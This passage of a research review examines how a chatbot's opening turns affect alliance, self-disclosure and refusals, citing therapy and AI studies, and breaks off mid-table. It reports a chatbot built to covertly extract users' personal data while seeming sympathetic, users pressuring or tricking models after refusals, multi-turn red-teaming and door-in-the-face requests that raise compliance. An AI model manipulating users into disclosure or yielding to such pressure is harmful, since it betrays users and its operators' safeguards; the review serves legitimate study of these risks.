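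Suppose two patients rate the alliance in their first three sessions on a scale from 1 to 5. Anna gives 4.5 each time, and Ben gives 2.5, 3 and 3.5. Anna's ratings may reflect the goodwill she brings to everyone, while Ben's are rising, so something in his treatment seems to be working. Judged by the first session alone, Anna's treatment would look more successful than Ben's. If she recovers, her friendliness and her friends' support may explain it better than anything the therapist did in that session.

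If a high first alliance rating is mostly trait-like, it helps predict the outcome but offers little evidence that opening turns have a causal effect. The state-like part better indicates what a therapist can change, but its effect also varies. *Is Alliance Therapeutic in Itself?* (2022) reports a trial that randomly assigned 100 patients to supportive therapy or supportive-expressive therapy, which adds techniques such as interpreting the patient's relationship patterns. Improvements in a patient's alliance predicted lower depression afterwards more strongly in supportive therapy. One possible reason is that patients rely more on the relationship when the therapist uses fewer other techniques.

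*Untangling the alliance outcome correlation* separated differences in alliance between therapists from differences between patients of the same therapist. Therapists who generally formed better alliances had patients with better outcomes. Among patients of the same therapist, those with a better alliance did not have better outcomes.

All users of the same version of a chatbot have, in effect, the same therapist. If the finding carries over to chatbots, a company can't learn much from differences in how close its users feel to the chatbot. It would have to compare two versions, ideally by assigning users to them at random. Even among human therapists, the ones who form good alliances may simply be more skilled in other ways.

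### Ruptures and repair

The fifth premise of the argument is that repairing a relationship later is harder than starting it well. Psychotherapists have a lot of practice with repair, because their alliances with patients often deteriorate. This deterioration is called a rupture. The therapist and patient may disagree about the goals, stop working together on the tasks or feel a strain in their bond. Some ruptures are open arguments, but a patient may also just go quiet and give shorter answers.

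*Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (2019) combined 11 studies with 1,314 patients. Patients whose ruptures were repaired had better outcomes than those whose ruptures were not (r = 0.29, 95% CI 0.10 to 0.47). This correlation is about as strong as the one between alliance and outcome in general. *Alliance rupture–repair and treatment outcome in youth psychotherapy* (2025), a review of six studies of young people, found that successful repair was also associated with less dropout.

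Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Resolving therapist-client tensions may promote recovery* (2018), a commentary on the rupture research, raises the possibility that a repaired rupture is even better for patients than no rupture. According to the commentary, the comparison group included patients without any ruptures as well as those with unresolved ones. If repair does have this advantage, a mistake followed by a good repair might teach the patient that people can disagree and stay on good terms. Designing a treatment around this would be reckless, since nobody can guarantee that the repair will work.

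The evidence that repair causes the better outcome is weaker. A patient who is getting better may find it easier to forgive, and a therapist who is good at repair is probably good at other parts of therapy too. Studies that train therapists to repair ruptures come closer to testing cause and effect. In six such studies, with 276 trainees or supervisees, the correlation between the training and patients' outcomes was only 0.11. The confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.30, so the training may help a little or not at all.

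A rupture differs from a bad start because it damages an alliance that already exists. A patient who feels insulted in session six can weigh the insult against five good sessions, but one who feels insulted in the first ten minutes has no such history and may not return to hear an apology. The research on repair therefore makes it unlikely that early damage is permanent for patients who stay, but it provides much less evidence about those who leave.

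### Alliance with a chatbot

The link between alliance and outcome also seems to hold when therapy is delivered remotely. In the 2018 meta-analysis, the correlation for therapy by internet, email, video or phone was 0.275, almost the same as for face-to-face therapy, though this was based on only 23 samples. However, *Therapeutic Alliance in Technology-Based Interventions for the Treatment of Depression* describes studies in which the link appeared at one point in treatment but not at another, or in one form of treatment but not in the other. It also describes an internet programme, given alongside usual care, in which patients' alliance ratings after three weeks predicted their improvement even after adjusting for early changes in symptoms.

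Most of this research involves a human therapist in some way, but Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022) studied a chatbot in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*. Wysa is an app in which users talk to the chatbot about their feelings and get exercises based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change their habits. The researchers gave users the Working Alliance Inventory, a questionnaire, with "therapist" replaced by "Wysa". Of the 67,215 new users they invited, 1,205 agreed, finished the questionnaire and had enough symptoms of anxiety or depression to qualify.

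Within five days of installing the app, these users rated the alliance at 3.64 out of 5 on average and the bond at 3.98. Beatty and colleagues compare the bond score with those from studies of in-person outpatient therapy (4.00) and group therapy (3.80). They did not test these differences statistically, and the users were very different from the patients. They also mention an earlier study in which users of a mental health app reported, within five days, an alliance comparable to those in human therapy.

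The ratings of individual statements are more informative than the average. Users agreed most with "Wysa and I respect each other" (4.40) and least with the statement that the sessions had made them clearer about how they might change (2.92). They liked the chatbot more than they thought it was helping them change. It is also hard to know what people mean when they agree that a computer program respects them, since they may only mean that it was polite.

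Three days later, 226 of the users filled in the questionnaire again, and the average had risen to 3.75. The paper's abstract reports that alliance scores "improved over time", but also that the difference was not statistically significant. The two averages also come from different groups, since fewer than one in five of the original users answered the second time. If people who disliked the app had stopped answering, the average would rise even if nobody had warmed to the chatbot. Two of the four researchers worked for Wysa.

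The Wysa study didn't track changes in users' symptoms, so even a real rise in alliance wouldn't show whether the alliance helped. The study does show that some people report a bond with a chatbot within days, while patients may take several sessions with a human therapist to reach a similar score. It can't show how much of the bond came from the first conversation, let alone the first reply.

Beatty and colleagues also found small ruptures when they searched users' messages for signs of bonding and frustration. Fifteen people complained that the chatbot had misunderstood them or repeated itself. Some were forgiving, including one who wrote, "Don't worry. I will figure it out by myself and you're amazing!" This was a repair of sorts, but the user made it alone and still didn't get the help he had come for. A bond score could stay high despite repeated failures like this.

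*Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?* (2025) reviewed 28 studies published up to December 2024, 12 of them about chatbots. In one, a chatbot's alliance scores were 0.83 standard deviations higher than those for self-help reading, which is a weak comparison because people are unlikely to form much of a relationship with a book. Other studies in the review found that awkward conversations made it hard for some users to form a bond, and that people who did not get quick results were more likely to drop out.

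Wysa's staff wrote its replies in advance, and the app used AI to interpret users' messages. A generative chatbot composes each reply, so it can respond to a user's particular goals in a way that fixed text can't, but it can also produce replies that no clinician has checked. Its users might therefore report a stronger alliance than Wysa's users did and still be less safe.

### From sessions to turns

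"Early" in the alliance literature means the first five or seven sessions. At about 50 minutes each, seven sessions add up to almost six hours of conversation over nearly two months, while a user can read a chatbot's first reply in a few seconds. If therapist and patient each speak for half a minute at a time, the first session contains about 50 exchanges, so the first three make up 6% of it. Most patients fill in the alliance questionnaire after the session, so researchers can't tell from even a first-session rating what the first three exchanges contributed.

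A therapy session is more like a whole chat than a single turn, and a course of treatment is more like months of regular use. If so, the research suggests that the first several chats with a new system will predict a little of how things go later, partly because trusting people are trusting from the start. The research does not estimate how much a single reply affects the outcome.

Some of this research may still apply to opening turns, because agreement on goals and tasks can begin very quickly. When a woman writes that her mother has just died, a chatbot can ask whether she wants help with the funeral arrangements or wants to talk about her mother. If it misjudges what she wants, its next several replies could be useless to her. Flückiger and colleagues recommend that therapists work towards such agreement early in treatment, and in some of the studies in the 2025 review, the chatbot set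 the therapeutic goals at the start of the interaction.

The upward spiral may also have a counterpart in AI conversations. If feeling better makes people rate the relationship more highly, a first reply that solves part of the problem could strengthen the bond as much as a warm greeting.

Repair can happen faster in a chat than in therapy, because a user can object to a bad reply at once instead of waiting a week for the next appointment, and the chatbot can correct itself seconds later. But the user can leave just as quickly. A patient who walks out of a therapist's office still has an appointment to cancel, and the therapist may phone to ask what went wrong. Someone who closes an app usually hears nothing or gets an automatic notification. Many users may therefore leave after a bad first reply, before the chatbot has a chance to correct it.

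Nearly all of this research measures whether patients feel better, which is different from whether they are safe. If a patient with anorexia wants to lose more weight, a therapist will refuse that goal and try to negotiate a different one, which somewhat weakens the early alliance. A chatbot that helped the same patient plan a fast could get the highest score for agreement on goals and tasks, and probably a high score for the bond as well.

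## What early exchanges do to self-disclosure

A chatbot, like a therapist, can respond to a risk only if the person mentions it. The argument's second premise is that trust affects what people tell a chatbot. If so, a first reply that wins or loses a user's trust could determine whether he ever mentions that he has been saving up pills.

Self-disclosure means telling another party personal facts or feelings. Its breadth is the range of topics, and its depth is how private the information is. A man who chats about his job, his dog and his holidays discloses broadly but not deeply, while one who says only that he has been thinking about suicide discloses something deeply private on a single topic.

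### Social penetration theory and reciprocity

The psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out social penetration theory in 1973. According to the theory, two people grow closer as they tell each other more, usually starting with facts and preferences and moving towards fears and painful memories. At each step they weigh the likely rewards of opening up, such as sympathy, against risks such as ridicule. The theory therefore predicts that people will reveal little that is deeply personal in the opening turns of a first conversation.

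A well-known exception is that people sometimes tell their secrets to a stranger on a train because they don't expect to meet again. A chatbot is more like that stranger if it forgets its users and more like a friend if it remembers them, so it isn't obvious which pattern people will follow.

Deep disclosure between people is usually mutual. *Personally speaking*, a paper on conversational assistants, defines reciprocity as answering a disclosure with one of equal intimacy. *Getting acquainted*, a paper on children and robots, explains that people expect reciprocity because opening up is risky, and a partner who does the same balances the risk. A chatbot has no reputation to lose, so its disclosures don't balance anything, but people sometimes reciprocate anyway.

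### Benefits and costs of telling a chatbot more

If a woman asks a chatbot how many painkillers she can take in a day, and it knows nothing else about her, it will probably give the usual limit. If she has mentioned her liver disease, the safe answer may be lower, and if she has said that she wants to die, the chatbot shouldn't give her a number at all.

*Self-Disclosing Chatbot* (Park, Park and Seo) describes a program that tells students about its own worries before asking about theirs. Stress ratings based on these conversations agreed with a standard questionnaire at 0.94, compared with 0.86 for a chatbot that asked the same questions without disclosing anything. The students also named the causes of their stress more concretely. The researchers call the program a demonstration, not a screening tool, but it illustrates how more disclosure can give a system a more accurate picture of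 someone's problems.

The same information can also harm the person who gave it. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found medical records and payslips in people's conversations with ChatGPT. People may also become dependent on a chatbot if they get used to confiding in it and stop confiding in friends. Kwok and colleagues cite research that links heavier chatbot use to loneliness and emotional dependence, though lonely people may simply use chatbots more.

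### Chatbots that open up first

Researchers tested whether people reciprocate self-disclosure from computers long before modern chatbots existed. *Disclosure decisions* (Themistocleous, Pagiaslis and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Moon, published in 2000, in which a computer shared a fact about itself before each question. For example, it said that it could run at 266 MHz but was rarely used to its full potential, then asked people about the biggest disappointment in their lives. People disclosed more than when the computer only asked the questions.

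Later experiments varied how personal the machine's disclosures were. In *Dialoging Resonance* (2021), users disclosed more deeply when the chatbot did, and the effect was stronger in conversations about COVID-19 than about films. The paper suggests that a chatbot could start with emotional disclosures to encourage the user to do the same. But the finding is about depth rather than timing, so the same disclosure might work just as well in the sixth turn.

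Reciprocity also doesn't always work. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) reviews studies in which the benefits depended on whether the chatbot's disclosure was relevant and seemed appropriate. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* describes other studies in which even deep disclosures by a chatbot failed to create intimacy.

A chatbot can encourage users to disclose more without making up a personal history. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) describes experiments in which small talk increased both rapport and disclosure. In another experiment, people gave more informative and relevant answers to a chatbot that used active listening than to one that gave generic replies.

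Zhan and colleagues tested how much personal information a chatbot can extract if its operator wants it to. They randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots that behaved in one of four ways:

- An ordinary chatbot just held a conversation.
- A direct chatbot kept asking for personal details.
- A helpful chatbot dealt with the user's request before asking for details.
- A sympathetic chatbot also offered emotional support, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

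The direct and helpful chatbots collected the most information. The sympathetic one collected less, but far more than the ordinary one, which got almost nothing. People trusted the sympathetic chatbot about as much as the ordinary one and saw less privacy risk in it than in the direct and helpful ones. They were also less likely to lie to it. Of the 40 participants the researchers confirmed had given false details, 33 had talked to the direct or helpful chatbot and 4 to the sympathetic one. One user of the direct chatbot wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated".

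The sympathetic chatbot made people comfortable and fairly honest while it worked against their interests, so a user's openness is not a reliable sign of safety. The experiment provides weaker evidence about opening turns, because each chatbot kept up its behaviour throughout the conversation. People might have stopped confiding in the sympathetic chatbot if it had turned cold after its first reply.

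### Easy questions and opening promises

Themistocleous and colleagues gave 1,276 British participants an online questionnaire with 18 personal questions, on subjects from shopping to drug use and sex, and varied the order of the questions. Participants could decline to answer any of them. They answered 93.9% of the questions when the mildest came first, 91.4% when the order was random, and 89.8% when the most intrusive came first.

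The opening therefore had a small effect. The best and worst orders differed by about three-quarters of one question out of 18. An earlier study found the opposite, perhaps because the later questions seemed harmless after a shocking start. A questionnaire from a fictional data company is also quite unlike a chat, where the other party can respond to answers.

Some participants also read a statement before each question. Explaining why the company wanted the information slightly increased the number of answers, but irrelevant facts about the company did not. In Moon's earlier study, people disclosed more to a computer when it described its processor speed, so either the effect depends on the setting or people have since grown more suspicious.

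Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, come closer to changing only the start of a chat. Their chatbot introduced itself either as a friendly stranger who would forget the conversation or as a companion who would remember it and get to know the user. Each participant talked to one version twice over two days, once about loneliness and relationships and once about hobbies and tastes.

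People felt more comfortable opening up to the stranger than to the companion when the conversation began with loneliness. When it began with hobbies, comfort did not differ significantly, and people who talked to the companion enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to continue. Some participants found the companion intrusive unless it had started with easier subjects. A warm, familiar opening can therefore backfire if the chatbot asks something painful straight away. This fits social penetration theory, and people's greater comfort with the stranger fits the exception for strangers on trains.

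But these results concern only how comfortable people felt, not how much they disclosed. The two versions also differed in more than their first lines. At the second session, for instance, only the companion displayed the previous conversation. The stranger's promise to forget was also untrue, since the researchers logged the messages, although they didn't read them. A company could use the same promise to make people comfortable and then keep everything they said.

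### Five days of advice

If the first exchange determined how much people were willing to disclose, later conversations with the same system would add little. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who talked to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some used a model with no information about them, while others used one that received either summaries of their earlier chats or a profile based on a questionnaire.

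In all three groups, people reported deeper and more intimate conversations as the days went on, and their messages contained more disclosures. Reported depth rose by only about 0.12 standard deviations per session. People also felt closer to the model each day. Neither kind of personalization affected closeness or reported disclosure after the first session, or how fast they grew.

The first conversation evidently didn't determine how much people disclosed in later ones. It may still have had some influence, which the study couldn't rule out because it didn't randomly assign some participants a worse first session followed by the same four sessions as everyone else. Akbulut and colleagues also say they can't tell whether closeness led to disclosure or the reverse, so their results don't establish the second premise.

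On the first day, people with either kind of personalized model were less willing to take its advice than people with the ordinary one. The model that used earlier chats had none to use yet, so its different instructions probably caused the reluctance. By the fifth day, the gap had shrunk by about half for the group with questionnaire profiles. Their model's instructions and profile had not changed, so people seem to have got used to something that put them off at first.

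By the end of the week, people in two of the three groups felt less comfortable asking other humans for advice than they had at the start. The group with questionnaire profiles did not. One would expect such a drop if people were becoming dependent on the model, but the experiment had no group that went without AI, so the chats may not have caused it.

### The same message after different histories

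People's disclosures also enter the context, where they can affect the system's later replies. Kwok and colleagues studied this path in *Beyond Small Talk*. They divided disclosures into four levels of depth. For a user who works as a designer, these might be:

1. Public facts: he has been looking at sketches for a new device.
2. Personal preferences: he loves holding a prototype in his hands.
3. Personal meaning: he wants to be creative director but doubts whether he wants the attention.
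4. Emotional vulnerability: his chest tightens before he sends off his work, and he feels like a fraud.

A language model played the users. Each simulated user had one of seven emotional vulnerabilities, such as shame or a fear of abandonment, and talked about one of six areas of life, such as work or family. The researchers ran three conversations for each combination, or 126 conversations per model for each trajectory (a planned sequence of depths). The four models tested were Qwen3-32B, Phi-4, Gemma-3-27B and GPT-5.6 Sol.

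The main experiment paired users who moved gradually from public facts to emotional vulnerability with users who were emotionally vulnerable throughout. It also paired users who moved gradually from vulnerability to public facts with users who shared only public facts. The researchers then added the same final message to both histories in each pair and compared the replies, repeating this with messages at all four depths. A panel of three language models scored the replies on 26 behaviours.

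Of the study's 832 comparisons (2 × 4 × 4 × 26), 119, or 14.3%, showed a significant difference. After correction for the large number of tests, only about six of these should be false positives. Differences were most common in whether the model accepted or challenged the user's framing of his situation, appearing in 18 of 32 comparisons. The share of comparisons with a significant difference ranged from 25.5% for Qwen3-32B to 5.3% for Phi-4.

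In one example, a user said he was concentrating on work and climbing. After a gradual history, Qwen3-32B called this "a really smart and protective way to manage your energy". After a history of constant vulnerability, it called the same plan a "shield" against what he was really feeling. The second reply might be perceptive or presumptuous, depending on the user. The 14.3% figure includes all changed replies, whether or not they were safer.

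### Order and amount

The main experiment changed several properties of the history at once. Kwok and colleagues therefore ran further tests, which are more informative about the opening:

| What differed between the histories | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Order of disclosures, ending with the deepest | 5 of 416 (1.2%) |
| Order of disclosures, starting with the deepest | 1 of 416 (0.2%) |
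| Position of a single vulnerable message, from turn 1 to turn 6 | 8 of about 375 (2%) |
| Average depth, with the deepest message and its position fixed | 10 of 1,248 (0.8%) |
| Depth and number of deep turns together | 85 of 416 (20.4%) |

There was little evidence that the opening had a special influence. A vulnerable message in the first turn hardly ever affected later replies differently from the same kind of message in the sixth. Rearranging a whole conversation also made little difference, even though some rearranged versions opened with a personally meaningful disclosure instead of a public fact. The rearranged conversations differed from the originals about as much as fresh conversations generated from the same plan differed from each other.

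The last row compares users who were emotionally vulnerable in several turns with users who never were. Kwok and colleagues conclude that accumulated exposure to deep disclosure matters more than its order or any single moment. If so, the opening turns add to the total like any others. A user who starts with a painful confession and then talks about his schedule wouldn't change the model's later behaviour much more than one who confesses halfway through.

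This evidence against a special role for the opening is good but not conclusive. One vulnerable message may have too little effect to detect in any position, in which case moving it would reveal nothing. The reordering test that started with the deepest disclosure kept it first throughout, so the test barely changed the opening. Comparing several vulnerable turns with none is about the largest contrast the researchers could have created, so it's unsurprising that it produced the most differences. Varying average depth within a narrower range did almost nothing, which is some evidence against the idea that exposure simply adds up.

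### How long the effects last

The argument's fourth premise, that early effects last, has more support. Kwok and colleagues had users build up to emotional vulnerability by turn 7 and then return to public facts for four turns. They compared the replies with those in conversations that stayed shallow throughout. At turn 7, the replies differed in 38 combinations of model and behaviour. Four turns later, 30 of these differences were still detectable, and the typical difference had shrunk to 58% of its original size.

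In one of these conversations, a user told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks during a school project and then moved on to his timetable. When he later mentioned having to find the grading criteria, the model's reply still included advice on what to do if the search set off another attack. In the matching shallow conversation, the model gave only scheduling advice. A safety team would probably be pleased that the model still accounted for the panic attacks, but the user might have preferred to get on with his project.

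The test stopped after four shallow turns, so nobody knows whether the effect keeps fading or levels off. If the differences kept shrinking at the same rate, about a third of their original size would remain after eight turns. By the end of a long conversation, the user's first statements would then usually have less influence than recent ones.

Human supporters may move on from an emotional moment faster than models do. Kwok and colleagues compared eight models with people who had given emotional support in text chats, looking at how readily replies accepted the user's framing. As users opened up, this changed differently in three of the eight models than in the humans. When users retreated to shallower subjects, it changed differently in all eight. One human supporter reassured a student who was anxious about failing a test, then just asked for the score when the student started talking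 about the result. GPT-4.1 praised a user's tight budget before an emotional moment, but consoled him when he brought up the budget again afterwards. These two conversations were about different things, so they can illustrate the pattern but not prove it.

### Simulated users and real disclosure

The language model playing the simulated users missed its target in about a quarter of the turns that called for personal meaning, usually by one level. Excluding every conversation with a missed target reduced the 119 differences in the main experiment to 79, and the six differences from reordering to one. Some of that drop may just reflect the smaller sample. The panel that scored the replies was made up of three of the four models under test, so those models were partly scoring their own replies.

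The researchers could not separate depth from duration either. A user who sends five vulnerable messages has disclosed more deeply and for longer than one who sends none, and the disclosures may also be more recent when the final message arrives. The conversations had about seven to eleven turns, too few to learn much about someone who talks to a chatbot all evening.

The experiment also varied what the user disclosed but did not control the model's replies, so a developer can't use the results to determine whether a warmer first reply would change the sixth.

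Most importantly for the second premise, Kwok and colleagues measured how disclosure affects the model, not how the model affects disclosure. A real user whose plan the model called a "shield" might have felt understood and said more, or might have closed the app. The simulated user did neither because the researchers had fixed the depth of his messages in advance.

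## Refusing in the first reply

When the first reply declines the request, this refusal can change the rest of the conversation by affecting both the person and the model. The person may leave, ask again or say less. Real users may also take offence or switch to a rival chatbot, which simulated users can't do. The refusal also stays in the transcript, where it can affect the model's later replies. These two effects can work against each other. For example, a refusal that makes the model more careful may also drive away someone who needed help.

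### How people rate a refusal

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared five ways of answering a request that could be innocent or harmful. Their 480 participants, all in the US, rated eight replies each, or 3,840 in total. For each rating, the participant read a question, a motive for asking it, and a reply written in advance by OpenAI's GPT-4o, then rated the reply for qualities such as helpfulness and frustration. One question asked for classic jokes, and the motive was either to fill a light-hearted coffee-table book or to rework the jokes into something offensive.

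Suppose that a user asks how to find out where a stranger lives. The five types of reply might then look like this:

| Type of reply | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines and says no more | "I can't answer that." |
| Explanation-based refusal | Declines and gives a reason | Says that it can't help because this could put someone in danger |
| Redirection | Declines and offers something related | Says that it can't help, but offers tips on keeping one's own address private |
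| Partial compliance | Gives general information and leaves out the usable detail, without an explicit refusal | Talks about why some addresses are public and others aren't |
| Full compliance | Does what the user asked | Gives specific steps |

Participants liked full compliance best and direct refusals least. Compared with full compliance, partial compliance lowered positive ratings, such as helpfulness and satisfaction, by less than half as much as direct refusals did. Explanations and redirections fell in between.

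The motive had almost no effect on the ratings. People playing someone with bad intentions also preferred full compliance, so a popular reply isn't necessarily a safe one. Participants' moral judgements about what was appropriate for the model to do also varied with what it had just done, even after the researchers accounted for motive.

The study can't show whether partial compliance improves a conversation, because participants rated single replies and couldn't write back. This may make partial compliance in particular look better than it is. Zheng and colleagues define it as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, and a reader may need time to notice what is missing. A man who asks how to come off a sedative and gets a vague, friendly answer might think he has all the instructions he needs, whereas after a flat refusal he would at least know that he has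 to ask a pharmacist.

Zheng and colleagues found that partial compliance was also rare in practice, with nine models using it less often than the other kinds of refusal. They also found that six AI systems that score replies, including five of the kind developers use to train models, often ranked it last. Training may therefore be steering models away from the kind of refusal that people mind least.

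In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a longer series of replies. Their 599 participants each had 18 interactions with a system that never refused, refused occasionally or refused often. When it refused, the system said only that it was unable to answer, so the refusals weren't about safety. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with wrong answers, and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated wrong answers less accurate than correct ones. Adding an explanation made refusals more acceptable when they were occasional, but not when they were frequent.

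Participants didn't rate the answers of the systems that admitted their limits by refusing as any more accurate than those of the system that always answered. An early refusal may therefore lose a developer some goodwill without making later replies more credible, though people could see a safety refusal differently.

### What refusals say and how people take it

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how current models word their refusals. The researchers sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and classified the 3,200 responses by whether the model complied, what reason it gave if it didn't, and how it phrased the refusal. A language model did most of the classifying, after the researchers had checked its labels against human ones.

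The models did not comply 77% of the time. They gave an ethical reason in 70% of these refusals, for instance that the request was harmful or illegal, and no reason in 23%. They cited their own rules in only 6% and a lack of ability in 1%. Refusing with "my guidelines don't allow this" puts the blame on the company, whereas "this would be wrong" puts it on the user.

About 90% of the refusals were explicit. 55% included an offer to help with something else, and 39% provided a safer alternative. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer.

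Refusals about suicide and self-harm were the most sympathetic, but around 40% of them still presented the request as wrong. Li and colleagues worry that this could deepen the shame of people who already blame themselves. They studied only the models' words, so they can't say how often users feel more ashamed as a result.

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, asked people about refusals directly. They surveyed 53 people in the US, including 32 who had used language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, and then interviewed 16 of the 53. One user said of her first refusals, "I felt shame when it said 'I can't talk about that'". Another was chatting about how alcohol affected him more as he got older when the system told him that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt that it was no longer on his side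 and began to wonder what would happen to the information he had given it.

His account illustrates the argument's first two premises, that the system's behaviour affects trust and that trust affects disclosure. But it is one man's memory of one conversation, and the overall picture is less bleak. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, users rated a set of refusals 3.64 on average and professionals rated them 4.07, both close to the neutral midpoint. The researchers collected many of these examples from news stories and Reddit, where people are more likely to post about bad experiences. One interviewee, who had been angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, later decided it had done the right thing.

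Some interviewees had grown attached to the system before it refused them. One said that he felt he was losing a friend, and another felt "kind of betrayed". Someone in their first ever chat has not yet formed such an attachment. The interviews therefore suggest that a refusal may hurt more when it comes later, the opposite of what one would expect from the claim about opening turns.

They also cast doubt on partial compliance as a long-term solution. One frequent user distinguished "hard" refusals from "soft" ones, which steer the conversation elsewhere without saying so. She thought soft refusals might feel gentler to newcomers, but she had come to prefer hard ones because she could tell what was happening. Participants in *Let Them Down Easy!* saw each kind of reply only once or a few times, so they had little chance to develop this sort of suspicion.

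### Whether people leave, ask again or go elsewhere

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used two large public collections of real chats to study what people do after a chatbot refuses in its first reply, which ratings and interviews don't show. Many chatbots pick their words partly at random, so the same model can refuse a message in one conversation and answer an identical message in another. This randomness gives researchers something close to a natural experiment.

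Kireyev compared first messages with similar content and a similar risk score, and checked whether the user wrote again after the first reply. The analysis estimates

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

where T = 1 means that the first reply was a refusal. Y(1) is 1 if the user would write again after a refusal and 0 if not, and Y(0) is the same for a reply that isn't a refusal. The result is the average effect of refusing in the conversations where the model did refuse, which may differ from the effect of refusing everyone.

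Thirteen combinations of model and chat collection had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal reduced the share of continuing users by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop, 17.4 points, was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The drops for the November 2023 and January 2024 versions were 13.4 and 9.8 points.

A simple comparison would have exaggerated the effect of refusals for some models, because people who send risky messages tend to stop sooner whatever the reply. With Koala-13b, an early open model, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after other replies. After adjustment, the estimate fell to 3 points and was no longer statistically significant.

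The effect also depends on who is asking. The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points in a sample of general traffic but 2.9 points in a sample that Kireyev had selected for risky messages. The analysis assumes that the content and risk score of the first message capture everything that affects both refusals and leaving. An unusual writing style, for example, could affect both without showing up in either measure.

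Most of the people who stayed didn't accept the refusal. Of the next messages that contained any text, 58% repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried to pressure or trick the model into complying. Only 6.5% of messages after an answer used pressure or tricks. When people persist after a refusal, the safety of the conversation depends on the model's next reply.

Chat logs don't show what the other users did next. A user who stops writing after a refusal may have dropped a plan to hurt someone, which is the purpose of refusing. He may also have found the same information through a search engine or another chatbot. Kireyev cites a study by Pasch of about 50,000 votes on a website where people compare replies from two models. Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons, against 36% for ordinary replies. The study didn't adjust for what people had asked, but it suggests that many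 users who are refused would choose a rival chatbot if they had one open.

Both chat collections came from sites that attract enthusiasts and testers, who may be more persistent than ordinary users or care less about the answer. The percentages could be quite different for frightened people using a health app. Leaving could also be the most dangerous outcome for them, because the chatbot can no longer direct them to help.

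### Refusals in five-turn test conversations

An opening refusal also becomes part of the context. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) found that conversations that began with a refusal differed sharply from conversations in general. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The researchers opened each test conversation with a message designed to draw out an unsafe reply, and a language model then wrote four more messages on the same topic. They tested six models from 2024 in seven languages.

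At least one of the five replies was unsafe in 54.7% of all conversations. The first reply was a refusal in 29% of conversations, and only 6.64% of those included an unsafe reply. Singhania and colleagues explain that a refusal stays in the context, which makes it harder to get an unsafe reply afterward.

Some of this difference comes from how the study counted unsafe conversations. A conversation with an unsafe first reply counted as unsafe whatever happened afterwards, while one that opened with a refusal could only become unsafe later. The study's averages allow a rough correction. Out of 1,000 conversations, about 290 began with a refusal, 305 with an unsafe reply and 405 with a safe answer. About 223 of the 405 that began with a safe answer (55%) later became unsafe, compared with 19 of the 290 that began with a refusal (7%). So even among conversations that started safely, those that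 began with a refusal became unsafe much less often.

But the conversations also differed in what the simulated user asked for. Models often refuse blunt requests at once, and such requests are also easier to keep refusing. A model that refuses an opening demand for bomb-making instructions would probably refuse the next four messages about bombs too, even if someone had deleted the first refusal from the transcript. In a conversation about something more ambiguous, such as the treatment of farm animals, the model might answer at the start and give a questionable answer later.

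The study contains some evidence of this problem. The models refused 49% of the opening messages from a public set of test questions, which tend to be direct, but only 12% of those that experienced testers wrote by hand. Conversations from the two sources differed from the first message onwards, so comparing how they ended doesn't isolate the effect of the refusal.

Differences between models could also mislead, since a cautious model will refuse more first messages and give fewer unsafe replies later. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap appears within single models too. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, 40.6% of all conversations became unsafe, compared with 8.2% of those that began with a refusal. This is good evidence that an opening refusal strongly predicts a safer conversation in this kind of test, but much weaker evidence that the refusal causes it.

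### A controlled test on nine models

To measure how much earlier turns affect a model's response to a later request, a researcher has to keep that request the same and change what comes before it. Jordan (2026) did this with nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. The title refers to a finding in social psychology that people who have just turned down a large request are somewhat more likely to agree to a smaller one.

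The main experiment used 60 awkward but fairly harmless requests. Each asked for the model's opinion on which institution of a certain kind, such as an airline or an advertising agency, was worst in some respect. Every model received each request in four situations:

- as the first message of the conversation
- after a harmless factual question on the same subject
- after a larger version of the same request, which models usually refused
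- after a larger request on an unrelated subject, which they also usually refused.

Jordan repeated each combination ten times. Two models from other companies judged the final reply without seeing the rest of the conversation, and the reply counted as compliance only if both classified it that way.

| Model | Complied when asked directly | After a harmless question | After the larger version | Change after an unrelated refusal |
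|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | +16.8 points |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | +10.7 points |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | −6.5 points |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | +0.3 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | −12.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | −11.8 points |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | −23.8 points |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −30.5 points |
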